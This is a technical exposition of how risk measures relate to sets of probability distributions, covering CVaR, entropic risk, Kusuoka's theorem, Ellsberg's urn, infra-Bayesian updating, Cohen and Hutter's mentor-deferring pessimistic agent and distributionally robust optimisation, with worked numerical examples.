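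If cash additivity fails, the weights need not sum to 1. For example, the quantity E[min(X, 0)]/α averages the losses and ignores the gains. It is the worst case over all weights between 0 and pᵢ/α, whatever their total, where pᵢ is the ordinary probability of outcome i. Requiring the weights to sum to 1 turns it into CVaR, and the maximisation over c in the earlier CVaR formula imposes this requirement.

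VaR violates subadditivity, so no set of distributions can reproduce it as a worst-case expectation. In the previous section's example, the 5% quantile is 0 for each of two bets but −100 for the pair. If the worst-case expectation over some set were 0 for each bet, each would have an expectation of at least 0 under every Q in the set. Because expectations add, the pair's expectation would also be at least 0 under every Q, so its worst case could not be −100.

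Without positive homogeneity, but with convexity, the acceptable payoffs still form a convex set, though not necessarily a wedge with its tip at zero. A separating surface may then miss zero, and the size of the gap is the penalty:

a(Q) = the largest value of E_Q[−X] over all acceptable X.

Here a(Q) is the largest expected loss under Q among the payoffs that the agent accepts. The rest of the proof works as before. Since X − V(X) is acceptable, its expected loss under Q is at most a(Q), so V(X) ≤ E_Q[X] + a(Q). The separating surfaces again show that this bound is tight.

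Under a coherent measure, this penalty is always zero or infinite. An agent that accepts a payoff with an expected loss under Q also accepts every positive multiple of it, so the expected losses have no upper limit and the penalty is infinite. Distributions with zero penalty make up the envelope, and the rest have no effect on the worst case. A convex measure also allows penalties in between, and Föllmer and Weber describe its distributions as plausible models taken "more or less seriously" depending on the penalty.

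### CVaR as a cap on density ratios

The envelope of CVaR at level α consists of every distribution Q whose density with respect to the ordinary distribution P is at most 1/α. With finitely many outcomes, this means qᵢ ≤ pᵢ/α for every outcome i.

To minimise the expected payoff under this cap, the adversary raises the probability of the worst outcome to its limit, then the next worst, and continues until no probability is left to assign. Since it multiplies each original probability by 1/α, it has none left once it has covered the worst share α of cases. All cases in that share are scaled up by the same factor and the others get zero probability, so the expected payoff is the mean payoff in the worst share α, which is how the first section defined CVaR.

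For Risky at the 10% level, the cap of 10 produces the altered odds from the first section, with a 50% chance of disaster and an expected payoff of −40.

The cap also explains why the agent's preference between Safe and Risky switches at α = 60%. The cap there is 5/3, so the adversary can raise the chance of disaster to one in twelve, the break-even point from the first section.

Capping the adversary also limits the agent's caution. At the 10% level, the adversary can raise a one-in-a-million chance of disaster to at most one in 100,000, so the agent would accept a one-in-a-million chance of losing 99,000 in return for an otherwise certain gain of 1. Any outcome with zero probability under P also has zero probability under every Q in the envelope, so lowering α doesn't protect an agent against a kind of disaster that its model leaves out.

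### The entropic value as a price on divergence

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far Q departs from P. It is the average, under Q, of the logarithm of the density ratio:

KL(Q‖P) = Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ).

The KL divergence KL(Q‖P) is zero when Q equals P and positive otherwise, and it is infinite if Q gives any probability to an outcome that P rules out. In the dual representation of the entropic value, the penalty is KL(Q‖P)/θ, so a larger θ, which means a more risk-averse agent, reduces the adversary's penalty for any given departure from P.

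The derivation is short. Let Z = E_P[exp(−θX)], and define a distribution Q* by q*ᵢ = pᵢ exp(−θxᵢ)/Z. Taking logarithms gives

ln(qᵢ/q*ᵢ) = ln(qᵢ/pᵢ) + θxᵢ + ln Z.

Averaging this under Q, dividing by θ and rearranging gives

E_Q[X] + KL(Q‖P)/θ = −(1/θ) ln Z + KL(Q‖Q*)/θ.

On the right, only the last term depends on Q. It is never negative, and it is zero when Q = Q*. The minimum is therefore −(1/θ) ln Z, the entropic value, and the adversary's best choice is Q*.

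For Risky at θ = 0.05, Z is about 7.77, of which the disaster contributes 7.42. The adversary therefore sets the chance of disaster at 7.42/7.77, or about 0.955. The table compares this choice with three others.

| Chance of disaster under Q | Expected payoff | Penalty KL(Q‖P)/θ | Total | Within the 10% CVaR cap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 14 | 0 | 14 | Yes |
| 0.5 | −40 | 16.6 | −23.4 | Yes |
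| 0.955 | −94.6 | 53.6 | −41.0 | No |
| 1 | −100 | 59.9 | −40.1 | No |

The CVaR of −40 and the entropic value of −41 are nearly equal, but they come from very different distributions. If the disaster's payoff were −1,000 instead of −100, the CVaR adversary would still give disaster a probability of 0.5, for a value of −490. The entropic adversary would make disaster almost certain, for a value of about −940. The worst distribution under CVaR depends only on how the outcomes rank, so multiplying every payoff by the same positive factor leaves it unchanged, whereas the worst distribution under the entropic measure also depends on how far apart the payoffs are.

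Föllmer and Weber place both measures in a family with penalties of the form E_P[g(Z_Q)], where Z_Q is the density ratio of Q to P and g is a convex function. For CVaR, g is zero up to 1/α and infinite beyond it. For the entropic value, g(z) = (z ln z)/θ. When the function u is increasing, the optimized certainty equivalents from the previous section also belong to this family, with g(z) equal to the largest value of u(x) − zx over all x. The axiom of Fair-Coin Compensation, though phrased as a rule about side payments, therefore requires the adversary's penalty to be an average over outcomes of a term that depends only on the density ratio at each outcome.

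### Law invariance and Kusuoka's theorem

The general theorem allows the adversary to treat equally likely outcomes differently, but law invariance rules this out. Fröhlich and Williamson explain that if two distributions have density ratios that take the same values with the same probabilities under P, a law-invariant measure's envelope contains both or neither. The CVaR envelope has this property because its cap on the density ratio is the same for every outcome.

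Suppose one plan loses 100 if a well-tested component fails, another loses 100 if an untested component fails, and the agent's best estimate is that each component has a 5% chance of failing. A law-invariant V must give the two plans the same value. A coherent V without law invariance could let the adversary raise the well-tested component's failure probability only to 6% and the untested component's to 30%, which would give values of −6 and −30. Law invariance therefore conflicts with the requirement that an agent discount poorly understood options, at least when P contains only its best estimates.

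In exchange, law invariance gives the theory a much simpler structure. Kusuoka (2001), in *On Law Invariant Coherent Risk Measures*, proved that every law-invariant coherent measure with the Fatou property has the form

V(X) = inf over m in M of ∫ CVaR_α(X) m(dα).

Each m in the set M distributes a total weight of 1 over the levels α from 0 to 1, where level 0 stands for the worst possible payoff. For each m, the agent averages the CVaRs using these weights, and then it takes the lowest average.

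The proof idea is that law invariance lets the adversary take any Q in the envelope and reassign its density ratios to different outcomes. The most harmful arrangement puts the largest ratio on the worst outcome, the next largest on the next worst, and so on. This gives a weighted average of quantiles whose weights never increase from the worst cases to the best. Any such pattern of weights is a sum of flat blocks, each covering some worst share α of cases, and a single flat block is a CVaR. For example, a weight of 3 on the worst fifth of cases and 0.5 on the rest is an equal mixture of the 20% CVaR and the mean. For Risky, the 20% CVaR is −10 and the mean is 14, so the mixture gives 2.

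The theorem requires a probability space without atoms, one fine enough to generate a continuous random number, so it can fail in the two-outcome example. Let V(X) be the payoff in the ordinary outcome, regardless of the payoff in the disaster. Rockafellar calls this kind of measure "guessing the future" and hardly recommends it, but it satisfies all four coherence axioms. It is also law-invariant, though only because no two different payoffs have the same distribution when the outcomes have probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05. Its value for Risky is 20, which is more than the mean of 14, whereas no CVaR exceeds the mean. Coherence alone therefore does not make an agent cautious, because a coherent measure stays at or below the expected payoff for every X only if P belongs to its envelope.

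If M needs only one m, and m puts no weight on level 0, V is a spectral measure:

V(X) = ∫₀¹ q_u(X) w(u) du,

where q_u(X) is the quantile at level u, and the weight w(u) is non-negative, never increases with u and integrates to 1. The function w is a profile of the agent's caution, showing how much each part of the distribution counts. VaR doesn't fit, because it puts all its weight on one quantile and none on the worse ones.

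Kusuoka shows that a single weighting m is enough exactly when V also satisfies comonotone additivity. The measures that Majumdar and Pavone recommend for robots are therefore the spectral ones, along with limiting cases that put weight on the worst possible payoff. Other law-invariant coherent measures, such as the one in the previous section under which tossing a coin lowered the risk, need several weightings.

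Kusuoka's article also gives a reason to prefer CVaR to other replacements for VaR. Any law-invariant coherent measure that is always at least as cautious as VaR at level α is also at least as cautious as CVaR at that level. CVaR is therefore the least cautious choice in this class for a supervisor who wants subadditivity without ever lowering a capital requirement set by VaR.

### Sorting measures by their upper probabilities

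An envelope also gives every event an upper probability, the highest probability that any Q in the envelope assigns to it. This upper probability equals the risk of a payoff that loses 1 if the event happens and is 0 otherwise. Under a law-invariant measure, the upper probability depends only on the event's ordinary probability t, so a single curve φ(t) describes how the agent inflates the probabilities of bad events. For the expected payoff, φ(t) = t. For CVaR, φ(t) is the smaller of t/α and 1. For the worst possible payoff, φ(t) is 1 whenever t is above zero.

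Fröhlich and Williamson classify the law-invariant coherent measures by this curve, but different measures can have the same curve. MaxVar is the expected value of the lower of two independent draws of the payoff, so V(X) = E[min(X₁, X₂)]. The Dutch risk measure replaces every payoff above the mean with the mean and takes the expectation, so V(X) = E[min(X, E[X])]. Both have φ(t) = 2t − t², and both give Risky a value of 8.3. They can differ when there are three outcomes. For a payoff of 0, 10 or 20 with equal probability, MaxVar gives about 5.6 and the Dutch measure about 6.7.

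Among law-invariant coherent measures with the same concave φ, the spectral one is the most cautious, because its envelope contains every distribution that gives no event more than its upper probability. MaxVar is the spectral measure for its φ, and the Dutch measure is the least cautious measure with that φ.

No other coherent measure has the same curve as CVaR, so for an agent with that curve, its attitude to simple bets on events determines its attitude to every other payoff. The same is true of weighted averages of the mean and a single CVaR.

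How a measure treats very rare disasters depends on the slope of φ at zero, which is the largest factor by which the adversary can multiply a tiny probability. The slope is 10 for the 10% CVaR and 2 for MaxVar and the Dutch measure. If the slope is finite, the risk of a payoff that is never positive can't exceed the slope times its expected loss, however rare and severe the loss is. A designer who wants caution to grow faster than expected loss as disasters become rarer and larger needs a φ with an infinite slope at zero. For instance, the spectral measure with φ(t) = √t treats a one-in-a-million disaster as if it were 1,000 times more likely, or one in a thousand.

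### Whose distributions are these?

The proof builds 𝒬 from V and doesn't depend on why the agent values payoffs as it does. Nobody has to believe the distributions in 𝒬 or even consider them possible. In the running example, the agent knows the chance of disaster is 0.05. Under the 10% CVaR it acts as though the chance could be 0.5, but only because it dislikes bad outcomes. Fröhlich and Williamson call this "hallucinated" ambiguity.

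The agent also doesn't act as if it believed any single distribution in the set. Suppose someone offers it free insurance that pays 100 in the disaster and nothing otherwise. On its own, the insurance has a 10% CVaR of 0, because the worst distribution for it is the one where disaster never happens. Combined with Risky, it produces a payoff of 20 or 0, which has a value of 10 because the worst distribution for the combination gives disaster an even chance. Risky alone has a value of −40, so adding the insurance to Risky is worth 50.

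Singh and colleagues used the theorem to infer people's envelopes from their choices. Ten people in a driving simulator followed an erratic lead car as closely as they could without hitting it. A model that fitted a risk envelope to each driver predicted their behaviour better than one that assumed they were risk-neutral, especially when a collision was possible. Singh and colleagues suggest reading an envelope as uncertainty about the true probabilities. But a driver who knew the odds and disliked risk could have the same V as one who was unsure of the odds, and their choices would then yield the same envelope.

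## Can the set of distributions stand for what an agent does not know?

An agent that knows the odds but dislikes bad outcomes can have the same risk envelope as an agent that doesn't know the odds. An observer then can't tell the two apart from a single round of choices, but can by watching how their choices change after new evidence.

Suppose the forty trials of Risky, two of which ended in disaster, grow to 40,000 trials with 2,000 disasters. A standard 95% confidence interval for the chance of disaster shrinks from 0.6%–17% to 4.8%–5.2%. An agent that takes the worst case over the interval values Risky at about −0.3 before the extra trials and 13.7 after them, so it switches from Safe to Risky. An agent that applies the 10% CVaR to the estimated odds values Risky at −40 both times, because the extra trials change neither the estimated chance of disaster, which stays at 5%, nor how bad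 a disaster is.

### Ellsberg's urn

The economist Daniel Ellsberg published a thought experiment in 1961 that distinguishes the two agents without new data. In the version given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), an urn holds ninety marbles. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Each of four bets on the next marble pays 90 or nothing.

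| Bet | Wins if the marble is | Chance of winning | Worst-case expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | red | 1/3 | 30 |
| II | blue | 0 to 2/3 | 0 |
| III | red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 | 30 |
| IV | blue or yellow | 2/3 | 60 |

Many people prefer I to II and IV to III, but no single distribution can explain both preferences. If r, b and y are the chances of the three colours, preferring I to II requires r > b, while preferring IV to III requires b + y > r + y, which means b > r.

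Distorting the odds doesn't remove the contradiction either. However cautious it is, a law-invariant agent with one distribution still ranks these bets by their chance of winning, as long as it never values a better chance of the same prize less. An agent that takes the worst case over every possible mix of blue and yellow avoids the contradiction, as the last column shows. The worst case for bet II is an urn with no blue marbles, and for bet III it is an urn with no yellow ones.

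Bet III is bet I plus a prize on yellow, and bet IV is bet II plus the same prize. The prize has a worst-case value of 0 on its own and adds nothing to the worst-case value of the bet on red. It raises the worst-case value of the bet on blue by 60, because the number of blue and yellow marbles together is always sixty. The prize therefore hedges the bet on blue, and subadditivity allows a risk measure to count that hedge as a reduction in risk.

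Many experiments have found this pattern, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites some in which it was rarer than people usually assume. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) suggest instead that people suspect whoever offers a bet has an advantage over them. A player with a single distribution can make Ellsberg's choices when playing against someone who might rig the urn. So the choices rule out a known urn with distorted odds, but they don't prove that the player is averse to ignorance itself.

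### Preferences that imply a set

In *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989), Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the worst-case rule from axioms about preferences. Their options assign a lottery with known odds to each state of the world, such as the colour of the marble. Mixing option f with option h means running f's lottery with probability α and h's with probability 1 − α, whatever the state. The independence axiom of ordinary expected utility requires that mixing f and g with the same third option h, in the same proportion, never change which is better. Ellsberg's choices violate this axiom. Mixing each of I and II half and half with a bet on yellow produces III and IV with half the chance of winning, and the ranking reverses.

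Gilboa and Schmeidler replace independence with a weaker axiom, certainty independence, which applies only when h has the same outcome in every state. They add an axiom of uncertainty aversion, under which a mixture of f and g is at least as good as either if f and g are equally good. As with the earlier urn of red and black balls, tossing a fair coin to choose between the bets on blue and yellow raises the worst case, here from 0 to 30.

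These axioms, together with standard ones such as monotonicity and continuity, hold exactly when the agent ranks options by their lowest expected utility over a closed convex set C of distributions. Let X be the utility of an option in each state. Mixing an option with a constant rescales and shifts X, so certainty independence makes V positively homogeneous and cash additive. Uncertainty aversion makes V convex. V is therefore the cautious value of a coherent risk measure, with utility in place of money.

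*Ambiguity Aversion, Robustness, and the Variational Representation of Preferences* (Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini, 2006) weakens certainty independence again. Under its axiom, replacing one constant h with another can't reverse a ranking if α stays the same, but changing α can. V is still cash additive but no longer positively homogeneous, which leaves a convex measure.

| Preferences | When mixing with h preserves the ranking | V(X) |
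|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | For every h | E_Q[X] for a single Q |
| Maxmin | For every constant h | min over Q in C of E_Q[X] |
| Variational | For every constant h, if it does for one constant at the same α | min over all Q of { E_Q[X] + a(Q) } |

In both theories, the utility function represents the agent's attitude to known odds. If the agent knows that Risky's chance of disaster is 0.05, its set contains only one distribution, and if the payoffs are already utilities, a maxmin agent accepts Risky and values it at 14. Ambiguity aversion makes an agent discount options it understands poorly, but it doesn't make the agent avoid rare disasters whose odds it knows.

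The set also depends on how averse the agent is to ignorance, not just on what it doesn't know. Suppose one agent believes that the share of blue marbles lies between 1/6 and 1/2, and values each bet by its worst case. Another considers every share from 0 to 2/3 possible, but gives half its weight to the worst case and half to a best guess of 1/3. Both value the bet on blue at 15, and they agree on the value of every other bet on the urn. The second agent is more ignorant but less averse to ignorance, so the same C describes both agents' choices.

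The statistician Peter Walley reached the same formula from betting prices. In *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991), he defines the lower prevision of a gamble X as the highest price an agent would pay for it. Lower previsions are coherent if the price is never below the lowest possible payoff, if it scales with the gamble, and if the price of two gambles together is at least the sum of their separate prices. The other axioms for V follow. For cash additivity, V(X + m) ≥ V(X) + m because m is certain, and subtracting m from X + m gives the reverse inequality, V(X) ≥ V(X + m) − m. Coherent lower previsions are therefore exactly the cautious values of coherent risk measures.

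However, Walley doesn't require the agent to choose the option with the highest lower prevision. The agent would pay at most 0 for the bet on blue and would sell it for no less than 60, and at prices in between it may decline to do either. A gambler can reasonably decline both, but an AI agent has to do something at each step, even if only to wait. Maximising V is an additional rule, which Gilboa and Schmeidler derive from axioms that include the assumption that the agent can rank any two options.

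### A prior over partial descriptions

An agent that acts many times also has to learn. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism for such agents and introduced it in 2020 in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. A Bayesian agent spreads its belief over hypotheses that each give exact probabilities for everything it might observe, and the usual guarantees assume that one of these hypotheses is true. But the real world contains the agent itself and other agents at least as complex, so no hypothesis the agent can compute will describe that world exactly.

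Diffractor and Vanessa let a hypothesis describe only part of the world, such as "every other bit is 0". Mathematically, it is a closed convex set of distributions, which the philosopher Isaac Levi called a credal set. The agent has a prior weight wᵢ for each hypothesis 𝒬ᵢ and values a payoff at

V(X) = Σᵢ wᵢ · (min over Q in 𝒬ᵢ of E_Q[X]).

V averages across hypotheses and takes the worst case within each. It is still coherent, because a weighted average of coherent values satisfies all four axioms. Brittany Gelb's introductory series, *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, extends the idea to decision processes in which each action leads to a credal set of next states. An agent can then merge many detailed states into one coarse state and still have a guarantee.

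The difficulty is how to update the set after an observation. Diffractor and Vanessa show with a small game that an agent can undermine its own earlier plan if it takes the obvious approach, which is to update every distribution separately by Bayes' rule and take the worst case over the results. In the game, the agent sees the result of a fair coin flip and says "heads" or "tails". In the first possible environment, COPY, it earns 1 for naming the side shown and 0 otherwise. In the second, REVERSE HEADS, it earns 0.5 after tails whatever it says, while after heads it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The agent has no probabilities for the two environments.

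The agent should clearly say "tails" after tails, so it only has to decide what to say after heads. Always saying "tails" earns 0.5 on average in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS, for a worst case of 0.5. Naming the side shown earns 1 on average in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS, for a worst case of 0.25. The agent should therefore plan to say "tails" after heads.

Now the coin lands heads. Heads had a probability of one half in both environments, so separate updating leaves both in the set. Each answer earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so both answers have a worst case of 0. The agent no longer sees any reason to follow its plan, and a bonus of 0.01 points for saying "heads" would make it abandon the plan. Separate updating discards the expected payoff from tails, which was 0.5 in COPY but only 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. That difference was the reason to guard against REVERSE HEADS.

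Infra-Bayesian updating keeps this information. It replaces each distribution with a pair (λμ, b), where μ is a distribution, λ ≥ 0 is a weight and b is a fixed amount of payoff. The pair gives X the value λE_μ[X] + b, and a set of such pairs that meets some regularity conditions is an infradistribution. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, write the update on an observation L as

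(λμ, b) → (λμ restricted to L, b + λ × the expected payoff under μ outside L).

The agent then rescales the whole set so that a constant payoff of 0 is worth 0 and a constant payoff of 1 is worth 1. In the game, before rescaling, saying "heads" is worth 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS, while saying "tails" is worth 0.5 in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS. The worst cases are 0.25 for "heads" and 0.5 for "tails", the same as in the plan.

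After rescaling, REVERSE HEADS has an offset of 0 and COPY has an offset of 0.5. These offsets are the penalty in a convex risk measure, so a single observation can turn an agent's coherent V into one that is convex but not coherent. If the environments had given heads different probabilities, their weights λ would also differ, and V would lose cash additivity.

The update also makes the agent's beliefs depend on its goals, because the offsets depend on what it would have earned if events had gone differently. Gilboa and Schmeidler published an equivalent rule in 1993, and Kosoy and Appel combined it with the theory of learning agents. Updating each distribution separately is harmless for some sets with a special structure, which economists call rectangular.

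### What such an agent can learn

Researchers measure this kind of learning by regret. Let V\* be the best worst-case payoff per round that the agent could secure if it knew which hypothesis was true. Its regret over T rounds is T·V\* minus its expected total payoff. Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) gives the first regret bounds for a simple case in which the agent repeatedly picks one of many options and sees an outcome. Regret in this case grows as √T, so the average regret per round halves whenever the number of rounds quadruples.

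Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, made that bound depend less steeply on the number of dimensions. For reinforcement learning over T episodes of H steps each, with S states and A actions, they also proved a bound of order H√(S³AT), up to logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). They did not address how much computation their method needs.

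The latest result, from October 2026, fills part of that gap. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives a learner with polynomial running time and √T regret, up to logarithmic factors. The learner works when options and outcomes lie in balls, rewards are linear, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations that the average outcome must satisfy. No learner can improve on √T here by more than logarithmic factors, and several slight generalisations of the problem are NP-hard. Some hypotheses can't be learned at all. *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) studies a related task in which a predictor may name several labels at once. It proves that the lowest achievable number of mistakes over N rounds is roughly constant, of order √N or of order N, depending on the class of hypotheses.

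These learners are less cautious than their worst-case formula suggests. Kosoy and Pathak first describe a simpler learner, which keeps a region of average outcomes it considers possible and picks the option with the best worst case over that region. The region starts very small, and the learner enlarges it when the observed average falls outside it. So the agent begins overconfident and becomes more careful only after surprises, which is a good way to learn when a bad surprise does harm for only a few rounds. Neither the bandit bounds nor the episodic bounds cover a mistake that affects every later round.

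### Cohen and Hutter's pessimist

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) designed an agent for environments where mistakes can be permanent. The agent has a prior over a countable class of world-models and updates it by Bayes' rule. Each world-model is a complete probabilistic account of how the environment responds to actions. At each step the agent proceeds as follows.

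1. It lists the world-models from most to least probable and keeps the top ones until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, such as 0.95.
2. It finds the policy whose lowest expected return over these models is highest. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and later rewards count for less.
3. It draws a world-model and a model of its mentor at random from its current beliefs, and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. The mentor may be a human or a policy that people already trust.
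4. If the mentor's value exceeds the agent's own worst case by more than a random positive margin, or if the worst case is exactly 0, the mentor chooses the action. Otherwise the agent acts.

The worst case in step 2 is a coherent V over a finite set of models. All models in the set count equally, however improbable they are, and models outside it don't count. At β = 0.95, a model with a probability of 0.96 is the only one in the set, so the agent simply maximises expected return under that model.

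The main theorem concerns any event E that has never happened. With probability at least 1 − (1 − β)/w(μ_E), the agent never causes E for the first time, though the mentor might. Here μ is the true world, μ_E is an imaginary world identical to μ except that all rewards are 0 forever once E happens, and w(μ_E) is the prior probability of μ_E.

The proof works because μ and μ_E make the same predictions until E happens, so ordinary experience cannot make μ_E less probable relative to μ. If β is high enough, μ_E stays in the set, and any action that would cause E has a worst-case value of 0. The agent then picks another action, or calls the mentor if every action scores 0. The confidence interval for Risky shrank as trials accumulated, but this agent's doubt about unprecedented events rightly persists, because its experience contains no evidence about them.

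The theorem requires the agent's class of world-models to contain the true world and every world-model computable within certain limits of time and memory. It also requires that a program within slightly tighter limits can recognise E, and that the rewards actually received never fall below some positive number. Infra-Bayesianism was designed to avoid requiring that the class contain the true world. Cohen and Hutter meet that requirement with a class so large that no practical computer could run the agent.

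Designers don't have to describe E, or even think of it, but they do have to choose β, and the right choice depends on E. If μ_E has a prior probability of one in a million, a guarantee of 99% requires a β of at least 0.99999999. More complicated catastrophes generally have lower priors and require a higher β. Letting a mentor choose the actions for a period beforehand helps by making the true world more probable.

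"Unprecedented" also covers many harmless events. The thousandth time step, for example, has never happened before, and every action leads to it, so an agent with a high enough β must hand that step to its mentor. Cohen and Hutter nonetheless prove that the probability of a request to the mentor tends to 0 and that the agent's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's. The agent also does more than imitate. If a mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between rewards of 1 and ½, the agent settles into choosing the larger reward more than half the time, at any β. But as β approaches 1, the agent becomes almost certain never to take an action that the mentor would never take, provided that a program within the same limits can identify those actions.

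### Is worst-case reasoning paranoid?

An agent that planned for the worst imaginable outcome would have no reason to prefer one action to another, because a fatal stroke might follow any of them within the next minute. Kosoy replies that infra-Bayesian agents don't reason this way, because they have a prior over many hypotheses and take the worst case only within each. One hypothesis can put an upper limit on the chance of a stroke, and the agent can learn to rely on it.

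Kosoy is right that a possible loss doesn't affect the choice if it is the same for every option. In the running example, suppose the agent gives 95% of its prior to the hypothesis that Risky fails between 4% and 6% of the time, and 5% to the hypothesis that anything can happen. If "anything" includes a loss of 100 whatever the agent does, Safe is worth 0.95 × 10 − 5 = 4.5 and Risky is worth 0.95 × 12.8 − 5 = 7.16. The second hypothesis lowers both values by 5, so the agent still prefers Risky.

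But if the second hypothesis allows a loss only from Risky, Safe is worth 10 and Risky is still worth 7.16, so the agent chooses Safe. It does so whenever that hypothesis has a prior weight above about 2.5%. If the possible loss is 10,000, a weight of one in 3,500 is enough. An ordinary Bayesian who gave the same weight to "Risky is certain to fail" would get the same figures. An infra-Bayesian agent is therefore about as paranoid as an expected-value reasoner with the same prior, and someone still has to choose that prior.

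Aryal and colleagues, who built the first working infra-Bayesian agent, tested it on a choice between two slot machines. One machine paid out 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent had to find out which was which. In "risky" worlds, the better machine also occasionally lost the agent 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent had no prior probabilities for whether its world was risky or safe. The table gives median regret, measured here against the best policy for the actual world, and the share of runs with a catastrophe.

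| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, correct prior | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% risky | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, correct prior | 0.4 | 1.5% |

All the agents in the table always pick the machine they currently rate highest. Among them, the infra-Bayesian agent beat only the Bayesian whose prior was badly wrong. In mostly risky worlds it also beat a Bayesian that had the correct prior but explored by acting on hypotheses drawn at random from its beliefs; that Bayesian's median regret was 28.8. In mostly safe worlds the infra-Bayesian agent's regret was close to the maximum of 40, because it played the worse machine almost every time. The Bayesian hit a trap in 1.5% of runs and so lost roughly 15 points per run on average, less than the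 infra-Bayesian agent lost by avoiding the better machine. Kosoy's remedy, a prior over safe and risky worlds, would have turned the infra-Bayesian agent into the Bayesian, because it already had ordinary probabilities within each kind of world.

The remedy helps more when a hypothesis is truly partial, and there it depends on whether the agent can recover from a failed experiment. The hypothesis that anything can happen is compatible with all data, so good results never refute it. But the agent can try Risky a few times and stop if it goes badly, which gains a lot if the more optimistic hypothesis is true and loses little otherwise. Appel and Kosoy state this precisely: an agent with low regret on every hypothesis gets, on average, at least about as much reward as the most optimistic true hypothesis guarantees. An agent whose first failure ends the run can't use this strategy, so whether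 it ever tries Risky depends only on its prior.

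## How does distributionally robust optimisation relate to risk measures?

An agent that plans for a worst case over distributions needs to get the set from somewhere. An infra-Bayesian agent gets it from a prior over partial hypotheses. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) usually builds it from data, then picks the decision with the best worst case:

max over a of { min over Q in 𝒬 of E_Q[X_a] },

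where X_a is the payoff of decision a and 𝒬, the ambiguity set, holds the distributions to guard against. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a survey of the field, credit the idea to Herbert Scarf. In 1958 Scarf studied how much stock a newsvendor should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known.

The inner minimum is the formula from the dual theorem. DRO with a fixed set 𝒬 therefore maximises the cautious value of a coherent risk measure, and every coherent risk measure defines a DRO problem. *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities* (Fröhlich and Williamson, 2024) uses the neutral name "upper expectation" for the quantity, because finance and the theory of imprecise probability each have their own name for it.

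In DRO, the modeller first chooses a set of probability distributions, whose size has a statistical meaning, whereas with a risk measure the modeller starts from an attitude to bad outcomes and derives the set from it.

### What a set built from data can guarantee

An agent that estimates the value of many plans and picks the one with the highest estimate will usually get less than it estimated. If a hundred plans are all worth 10 and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2, the highest estimate will be about 15. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse.

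Suppose instead that 𝒬 contains the true distribution with probability 95%. When it does, every plan's true expected payoff is at least its lowest expected payoff over 𝒬. This includes whichever plan the agent picks, so with probability 95% the chosen plan's true expected payoff is no lower than the calculated worst case. 𝒬 can often be much smaller than this argument requires, because the bound can hold even when the true distribution lies outside 𝒬.

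Early work used sets of distributions with a given mean and variance. Such sets always include implausible distributions, and more data cannot shrink them to a single one. Most recent methods therefore start from the empirical distribution P̂, which gives each of N recorded outcomes a probability of 1/N, and take everything within some distance of it. A divergence ball of radius r contains every Q with

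E_P̂[φ(Z_Q)] ≤ r,

where Z_Q is the density ratio of Q to P̂ and φ is a convex function with φ(1) = 0. Choosing φ(z) = z ln z gives the KL divergence, and φ(z) = (z − 1)² gives the χ² divergence.

The entropic measure charges the adversary for KL divergence, whereas a KL ball caps it. The cap makes the measure coherent, and the two are linked by

min over KL(Q‖P̂) ≤ r of E_Q[X] = sup over θ > 0 of { −(1/θ) ln E_P̂[exp(−θX)] − r/θ }.

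An agent that optimises for the worst case in a KL ball therefore behaves like an entropic agent whose θ adjusts to each payoff. If all payoffs double, the best θ halves, and this adjustment restores the positive homogeneity that a fixed θ lacks.

### How fast should the set shrink?

For a χ² ball of radius r, the worst-case expected payoff is the mean minus √r standard deviations, provided that the distribution giving this value has no negative probabilities. Without that condition, a radius of 1 would give the same safety margin that earlier meant rejecting a free lottery ticket. The χ² ball values the ticket at 0, because the worst distribution in the ball gives a win zero probability.

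Suppose two of forty trials of Risky end in disaster. The mean payoff is 14 and the standard deviation is about 26.15, so Risky is worth 14 − 26.15√r, where r is the radius. Safe is worth 10, so the agent prefers Safe once r exceeds about 0.023. The table compares three rules for setting the radius that give the same radius at forty trials, assuming 5% of trials continue to end in disaster.

| Trials N | r = 3.84/N | r fixed at 0.096 | r = 153.6/N² |
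|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| 400 | 11.4 | 5.9 | 13.2 |
| 40,000 | 13.7 | 5.9 | 14.0 |

The agent switches to Risky after about 165 trials under the first rule, but never switches with the fixed radius, however much evidence it collects. Under the third rule it can switch after about 80 trials, but the guarantee weakens as trials accumulate. By the usual normal approximation, the calculated value is a true lower bound with probability 97.5% at 40 trials, 73% at 400 and barely more than 50% at 40,000.

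The first rule works because the error of an average shrinks as 1/√N, and a radius of order 1/N makes the safety margin shrink at the same rate. Kuhn and colleagues report that, in general, if the margin shrinks faster than 1/√N, DRO ends up behaving like ordinary averaging, and if it shrinks more slowly, the shape of the set dominates the result.

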